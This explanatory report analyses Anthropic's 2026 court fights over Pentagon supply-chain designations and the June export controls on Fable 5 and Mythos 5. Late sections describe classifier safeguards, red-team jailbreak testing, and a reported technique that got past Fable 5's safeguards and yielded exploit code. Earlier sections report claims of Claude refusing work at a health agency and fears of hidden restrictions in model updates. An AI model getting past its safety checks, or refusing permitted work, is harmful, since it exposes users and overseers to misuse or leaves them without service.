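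The government also asked for a more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. The test gives the government more freedom to restrain the speech of its employees and contractors, as long as its interest in running its own operations outweighs their interest in speaking. Lin said the test fits decisions such as ending a contract, but that a permanent ban across the government and an order to private companies to shun Anthropic went much further. She would have ruled for Anthropic under the lenient test as well. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. James Harlow, the Justice Department's lawyer, would not answer yes or no because he did not want to rule out an argument in a future case.

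### No notice and no chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legally protected interest. Damage to a reputation counts only when the government also removes a legal right or status. Lin found that the Pentagon had damaged Anthropic's reputation by officially labelling it an adversary of the United States, and that the company had also lost its right to be considered for federal work.

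She drew heavily on a decision issued nine days earlier. On 18 August the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The judges held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing before listing it. After that decision, it was hard for the government to explain why an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance deserved less protection.

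The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within thirty days or go to court. Lin accepted that officials may sometimes have to act first, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon had shown no such urgency, and it could control the risk from future models by not installing them. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic disprove the main reason for its designation in a letter to Michael. Instead, Anthropic learned the reasons only after it had sued, and it then disproved the main one within weeks.

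### The definition and the required steps

Federal courts can set aside an agency's decision if the agency exceeded its legal powers, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which roughly means without a reasoned basis. Lin found all three faults in the designation.

Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave it a veto over operations and so met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and not with a company that states its terms openly. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued at the hearing that a real saboteur would have agreed to anything the Pentagon asked and then carried out the sabotage. Lin said she would reach the same result even with the utmost deference to the Pentagon. The statute's limits would mean nothing if a supplier counted as an adversary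 for being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

She also thought the Pentagon could have protected itself simply by no longer buying Claude. The government objected that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor. But Michael had not given that reason in his memorandum, and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

The government conceded two procedural errors. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but no document showed that anyone had considered any, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The risk assessment came from Michael, although the Pentagon's regulation assigns it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such work for AI after a 2025 reorganisation.

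The government called both errors harmless and pointed to Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The missing discussion of alternatives seems the more serious error, because Congress specifically asked for it. The Pentagon could fix the other error by amending its regulation. Still, an assessment by somebody else would have had practical value, since Michael was in a difficult negotiation with the company whose trustworthiness he was judging.

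Lin found the decision arbitrary largely because of the order of events. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a vendor's background report dated 26 February, and Lin found no evidence in it of the supposed risks. Anthropic had dealt with many agencies for years without any recorded concern that it was a supply chain risk. Lin concluded from these facts and the government's changing explanations that the official reasons were a pretext.

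### Whether officials feared sabotage

Lin thought that the government's conduct before and after the designation was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She gave three examples:

- On 24 February Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
- On the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".
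- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

Michael's email is the strongest evidence of these. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". A new contract could have settled the argument over permitted uses, but it would not have stopped a company that was willing to sabotage its product in secret. The Defense Production Act threat is weaker evidence, since the government could need Claude and still distrust Anthropic. Mythos came later and involved other parts of the government, so it is little help in judging what Hegseth believed in early March. The government might also have argued that using a model to look for software flaws is safer than using it to plan military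 operations, but it offered no such explanation. When Lin asked whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer would involve confidential information and events after the designation.

Harlow himself argued that AI differs from other military equipment. The Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification, he said, but it cannot inspect a large model the same way. He argued that each new version gives the developer another chance to build in a restriction based on its own moral views, perhaps without telling anyone. He cited the commercial Claude model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of what could go wrong when lives were at stake.

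This is a reasonable worry about buying AI, but, as Mongan replied, it applies to every company that sells an advanced model. Harlow agreed that the government needed specific facts about Anthropic. He cited its refusal of the contract terms, the executive's question about a military operation, its disclosure of the negotiations, concerns about how it handled classified details, and an internal message in which Amodei harshly criticised the Pentagon. The message cannot have influenced the designation, because the press published it only on 4 March and nothing suggests that officials had seen it earlier. The refusals at the health agency justify testing a model carefully, but they are weak grounds for suspecting its maker of malice.

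### The America First Policy Institute's objection

The day after the ruling, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, published a short critique of it by senior fellow Joel Thayer. Thayer agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. In his view, a company may decline the government's business, but it cannot expect to be built into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute had also argued in a brief for the Washington case that such a supplier creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

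This is a sensible view of what the Pentagon should buy, but Lin's ruling does not force the Pentagon to keep such a supplier. The department can refuse Anthropic's terms and use another model, as MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, also pointed out. The institute's argument about intent is hard to reconcile with Section 3252, which applies only when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. If suppliers can endanger operations without meaning harm, that may be a reason for a broader law. The Pentagon's other designation rested on a different statute, which the Washington court read more broadly.

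### What Anthropic won and lost

In a separate order on the remedy, Lin declared the government's actions unlawful and permanently barred it from enforcing the two directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She cancelled the designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the final orders of eight civilian agencies, and sent the designation decision back to the Pentagon. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes, and Harlow predicted that the department would probably reach the same decision again. Lin refused because the errors went beyond procedure. She also refused to suspend her order for seven days.

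The judgment did not restore the Pentagon as an Anthropic customer. Harlow had told Lin in July that the Pentagon was still phasing out the company's products and expected to finish by 30 September. Mongan said that most other agencies had kept working with Anthropic after the March injunction, although two had paused their contracts.

Anthropic also lost several claims. It had argued that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized it. Lin held that the company had not shown this. It had cited four procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. This may be the most important of the defeats for investors. Lin ruled against the directive because it was retaliation and came without a hearing. She did not rule that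 a president lacks the power to tell every agency to stop using a company's products, so a future order with a better supporting record might survive.

Anthropic's other losses were narrower. It lost one statutory claim against five agencies, including NASA, because it had not shown that their steps were more than interim measures. The free speech and due process rulings still applied to those five. Lin dismissed every claim against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic conceded there was no evidence they had taken part.

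### The appeal

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, as Axios reported in *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). Later that month the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal to wait for the Washington court's decision on the second designation, and told the government to file a further motion within 21 days of the end of that case. The Washington judges ruled for the government on 25 September, but Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page on it. The California judgment remained in force after the Washington ruling, according to 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a report for a Chinese financial news site.

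An appeal against the August judgment would matter more than the April appeal, because a permanent injunction normally replaces the temporary one and leaves the court little to decide about it. The government usually has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so the deadline in this case was about 26 October. A week earlier, the Clearinghouse listed only the April appeal, which it described as ongoing. It is unclear whether the government filed another before the deadline.

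## The second supply chain designation and the Washington appeals ruling

The Pentagon's other designation is still in force. Hegseth signed it on 3 March 2026, the same day as the one Lin later set aside, but under a different law. It was issued under Section 4713 of title 41 of the United States Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters reported Anthropic's warning to investors a week later.

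### How Section 4713 differs from Section 3252

Both laws let officials keep a supplier out of government contracts and subcontracts. Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to make much the same written determination as Section 3252 does, and also to specify which kinds of exclusion the agency may use. Section 4713 defines risk more broadly than Section 3252, the older law, and the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), quotes its definition. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) and the legal forum Just Security explained Section 3252 when Hegseth invoked it. The table compares the two laws.

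| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the army, navy and air force | The head of any agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
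| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | The ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress put the last of these rules in a companion provision, which also bars every other court from reviewing an exclusion under Section 4713. But an appeals court generally can't be the first to hear a company's wider complaints against a president or cabinet secretary. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained that Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March.

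Hegseth used the urgency exception, which lets an agency head act first and give notice "as soon as practicable". Anthropic received a notice by email on 4 March but, according to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. By then the Pentagon was already removing Claude. Its chief information officer had ordered staff on 6 March to take out Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September, although the government had told Lin in July that it expected to need until the end of September.

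It is odd that the government called the danger too urgent for a warning letter but allowed six months to remove Claude. The government could answer that it urgently needed to stop new work with Claude, and that removing the model from existing systems overnight would have been dangerous. But according to Anthropic, Hegseth asserted the urgency in a single sentence. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon had chosen this rarely used law instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

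### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation while the case went on. It offered evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the request on 8 April, thirteen days after Lin blocked the other designation. The same three judges later decided the whole case.

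A court considering a stay asks whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and whether a stay would hurt the other side or the public. In its order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit called the legal questions "novel and difficult," set aside the likelihood of winning, and decided only on the balance of harms.

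The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Courts usually regard lost money as repairable, but Anthropic could not recover it from the government even if it won. This matters to investors because a later victory would not bring back any business the company had lost in the meantime because of the designation.

The judges still thought the losses would be fairly limited. They quoted Amodei's assurance to customers on 5 March that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. They also cited his message telling employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. Anthropic had needed to reassure its customers and convince the judges of serious harm within the same week, and the judges used the reassurance to discount the claim of harm. They accepted, though, that the losses could be significant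 if other agencies followed the Pentagon.

The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic against the military's position in the middle of a war. They wrote that a stay would force the armed forces to go on dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services", and they saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side. They probably overstated the effect of a stay, since the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. But a stay would have made it harder for the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude on its work.

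The order also described the reach of the designation more clearly than Hegseth had. It said the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told contractors not to use the company on Pentagon work, but had not stopped them from using Claude in work for other customers. Nervous customers could rely on that description more safely than on Anthropic's reassurances.

The judges agreed to hear the case quickly because the challenge was substantial. They told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed the point at the hearing on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson, whom George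 H. W. Bush appointed, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

### Whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote Section 4713 to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, so the law could not apply to an American company that openly stated its terms. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, rejected this. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On these meanings, a supplier can be a risk without any ill will. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

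According to the majority, Anthropic builds limits into its product. For example, it blocks Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. Katsas wrote that the company's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also relied on the reported disagreement about Claude's role in an overseas operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

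Henderson read the same definition more narrowly. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she thought it should be read in light of those terms. She concluded from the list and the legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

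She also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product. The company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept whatever the secretary demanded or risk a designation of its own. If it had no objection to autonomous weapons but refused to let its model be used on medical records, for example, the Pentagon could declare it a danger to the country.

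The majority has a serious argument from the statute's text. Congress wrote "any person" instead of the older law's "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others might not need malice. But "any person" can widen the range of possible saboteurs to include a criminal gang or a corrupt employee without including an honest vendor. The majority's reading also covers a great deal of ordinary software, such as a mapping program that controls its own operation to deny use to the eleventh user on a ten-user licence.

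Katsas could reply that an agency head must still find an exclusion necessary for national security and rule out milder measures. Those conditions would be a better safeguard if courts examined them closely, but the majority said national security assessments called for "more deference". Henderson therefore seems to have the stronger case on the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

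### New versions and the "clean break"

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the majority's reasoning did not depend on one. Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could refuse an update it distrusted, but it would then be left with an ageing model while other armed forces adopted better ones.

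This is a sensible description of the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier, but it applies to every developer of advanced AI, as Anthropic's lawyer had replied to a similar argument in California. The majority distinguished Anthropic mainly by its record of refusals and its unwillingness to sign the "all lawful uses" clause. The argument about updates therefore depends largely on the one about the contract, and Henderson's warning about the next vendor applies to it too.

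Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of taking the milder step of looking into each contractor's use of Claude, which would involve delay and expense. The Pentagon has many contractors, and Claude can reach their work through other companies' software, so declining to renew the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model from all of that work.

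### Why the missing notice did not matter

Section 4713, unlike Section 3252, gave Anthropic a right to be heard before the designation, and the company argued that Hegseth had no good reason to withhold it. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June.

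Hegseth refused two weeks after the oral argument, the day before both sides had to file extra briefs the judges had requested. Anthropic told the court about the refusal on 4 June. The court later combined the original case with a second petition, No. 26-1162, and took further briefs until August.

Courts often decline to send a case back when the agency would only make the same decision again, and nothing suggests that Hegseth would have changed his mind. But under this reasoning, the right to notice gives suppliers little protection. An agency can skip the notice, hear the supplier's objections after publicly committing to a decision, reject them, and then cite the rejection as proof that skipping the notice did no harm. Congress presumably required notice beforehand because officials can still change their minds then without public embarrassment.

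The majority similarly rejected the constitutional due process claim. It held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified letting Anthropic respond after the exclusion.

### The refusal and the speech

The majority applied a First Amendment retaliation test similar to Lin's. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which the judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious action against the company. They rejected only the claim that the speech had caused the exclusion.

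Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet in July 2025 the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract. Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth announced the exclusion only on 27 February, the day after Amodei finally refused the clause.

Anthropic pointed to phrases in Hegseth's post such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling". Katsas thought such rhetoric was seldom a good basis for judging whether an official had acted lawfully. In any case, he wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and found that the post was mostly about the contract, since Hegseth had complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded access for every lawful purpose.

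Henderson did not respond to this part of the opinion. She had concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the Constitution. Only two judges therefore supported the majority's view of the speech claim.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority examined the same few weeks and largely the same evidence, but they disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. Both courts could be right about their respective definitions, because a company that insists on a contract term can "manipulate" its product in the majority's sense without being an adversary subverting a system.

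Both courts applied the same First Amendment, and each used Anthropic's history to rule out one possible cause of the designation. Katsas reasoned that the company's speech could not be the cause because it had spoken out for years without trouble. Lin reasoned the same way about the two usage restrictions, which had also been in place for years without trouble. Both arguments are weakened by changes that came before the designation. The Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses" in late 2025, and the quarrel became public in early 2026.

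The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas summed it up as support for more government regulation of AI, which the Pentagon had tolerated. Lin gave more weight to Amodei's public account of this dispute, in a February interview and in his statement of refusal. The Pentagon's tolerance of a general essay in January is weak evidence of how its leaders felt when a supplier criticised their demands in the press.

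The two courts were also judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a failed negotiation explains fairly well. But the failed negotiation does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Lin considered those measures, and they are the strongest evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

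This does not fully reconcile the rulings, however. Lin found retaliation behind the Section 3252 designation as well, and Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March for the same reasons. The two courts contradict each other on whether speech motivated him.

Lin and Katsas also disagreed about the technology. Lin thought the Pentagon could protect itself from a bad update by testing it and not installing it, but Katsas thought an army cannot go long without updates. Lin saw the episode during the overseas operation as just one executive's remark to a contractor, while Katsas treated it as a dispute that gave the Pentagon reason to doubt the product. Deference explains some of their disagreement, but probably not all of it, since Lin said she would have reached the same result even with the utmost deference.

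### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full court to rehear the case. The second option, a rehearing "en banc", means a new decision by all the active judges, and courts reserve it for exceptionally important questions and for rulings that conflict with precedent. Anthropic said its case was both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its arguments:

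- The majority's reading gives the defence secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped a step that Congress required, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- The court's own precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act first. Anthropic said it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
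- The majority found no retaliatory motive although Hegseth had attacked the company's "ideology" and "defective altruism" in public, and although Lin had found direct evidence that speech motivated the parallel designation.

The third argument may be the best suited to a rehearing, because it is that the panel departed from the court's own case law. Only five weeks before the ruling, the same court had issued the Hesai decision on notice, which Lin relied on. The argument about unchecked power has the widest appeal outside the court. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition.

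Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the broad reading of Section 4713 could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The ruling could have that effect even though the court found no punishment of speech.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Those cases are encouraging for Anthropic, and judges appointed by Democratic presidents are a majority of the full court. But the odds are hard to judge from three successes without knowing how many petitions the court turned down, and appeals courts turn down nearly all of them. The petition was still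 pending when Morse wrote, and no report of an order on it had appeared by early December.

A decision to rehear the case would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but it would not lift the designation by itself. The exclusion would continue unless the full court suspended it or ruled for Anthropic. If the court refuses to rehear the case, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

### What remained in force

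The legal position did not change between 2 October, when Reuters reported the warning, and early December. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, but by December there was no sign that a higher court had suspended it.

| Measure | Position on 2 October and in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Not in force: Lin permanently barred its enforcement |
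| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Not in force: Lin cancelled it |
| Section 3252 designation | Not in force: Lin cancelled it and returned the matter to the Pentagon |
| Final orders of eight civilian agencies | Not in force: Lin cancelled them |
| Section 4713 designation | In force |
| Pentagon's removal order of 6 March | In force, with its 180-day deadline already past |
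| June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted by the Department of Commerce |

A defence contractor could therefore use Claude in its work for private customers and civilian agencies, but not for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies could also buy Claude themselves. But the head of any agency can invoke Section 4713, and under the September ruling could cite Anthropic's usage restrictions as a supply chain risk.

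## The June 2026 export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike the supply chain designations, which limited who could buy Claude, the export restrictions of June 2026 affected what Anthropic could sell to anyone. On Friday 12 June, the Department of Commerce told the company to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. That night Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

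### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets cybersecurity specialists use its models to strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

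Anthropic had been cautious with its first Mythos model, which it announced in April and released only through Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before releasing a public version, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

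Some of those safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that narrowly got past them would probably still be harmless. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped the company test the safeguards for thousands of hours, looking for jailbreaks, or ways around them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find one eventually.

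### The letter of 12 June

The restrictions lasted about two and a half weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disables both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
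| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

In his letter to Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The requirement applied immediately and "until further notice". Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

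### How using a model can count as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed regulations and usually changes them by publishing a rule. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) states that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

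Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second power fits the order badly because Lutnick applied the restrictions to every foreign national, including Canadians.

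The order covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, under this rule, an engineer in Boston who gives a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague in the same office has exported it to Brazil.

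It is much less clear that answering somebody's question "releases" a model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run their own copy. Fable 5's weights stay on the servers that run it, while the user sends a prompt and gets text back. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and businesses have relied on that advice since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release.

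One of the government's two possible replies was that access slowly gives away some of the technology through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

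The other reply is that a model's answers may be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thought this arguably covered some of what a model writes. That reading would justify blocking dangerous answers. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so a complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any particular kind of answer.

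Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face and thought it better than the one the Pentagon had for its designations. The legal case seems fairly good for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, but weak for restricting ordinary users. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many House members thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

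### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. But to serve only them, the company would have had to know every user's location and citizenship, and it said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show roughly where someone is, but not whether they hold a green card.

Business customers made this harder, because many of them build Claude into their own software. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a scheduling program that a software firm built on Fable 5. Anthropic's contract is with the software firm, so it may know nothing about the hospital's staff. If an Indian nurse on a work visa asks the program to change a shift, the request could count as an unlicensed export to India.

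Mythos 5 had few users, but Anthropic could not easily have checked them individually because they were organisations that also employed foreign nationals, and some of them were abroad. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the listed organisations together with "their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Until then, the order had barred some of the people who might have helped fix the problem from using the model.

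With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have collected proof of citizenship from some customers and served only them, but it was Friday evening and the order was already in force. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" but said it would comply. Access to its other models did not change.

### The flaw that Amazon's researchers found

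Lutnick had given no reasons, so the public learned the government's case from officials, often anonymous, and from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), this raised concern in the White House that China could access Mythos 5's abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the restrictions only after the company refused.

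Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness." The official said Anthropic had not taken the request seriously and had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials asked the company in their first call to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details.

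Anthropic's account of the flaw was much less alarming. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any faults, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models on the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

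But in its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do this too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, but the disclosure helps the government's case, because working attack code is closer to what Sacks described than a list of known bugs.

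The two sides also disagreed about how much the technique could unlock. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, the danger was serious, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Amazon declined to discuss the details. Anthropic's tests were not independent, but other experts took a similar view. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter.

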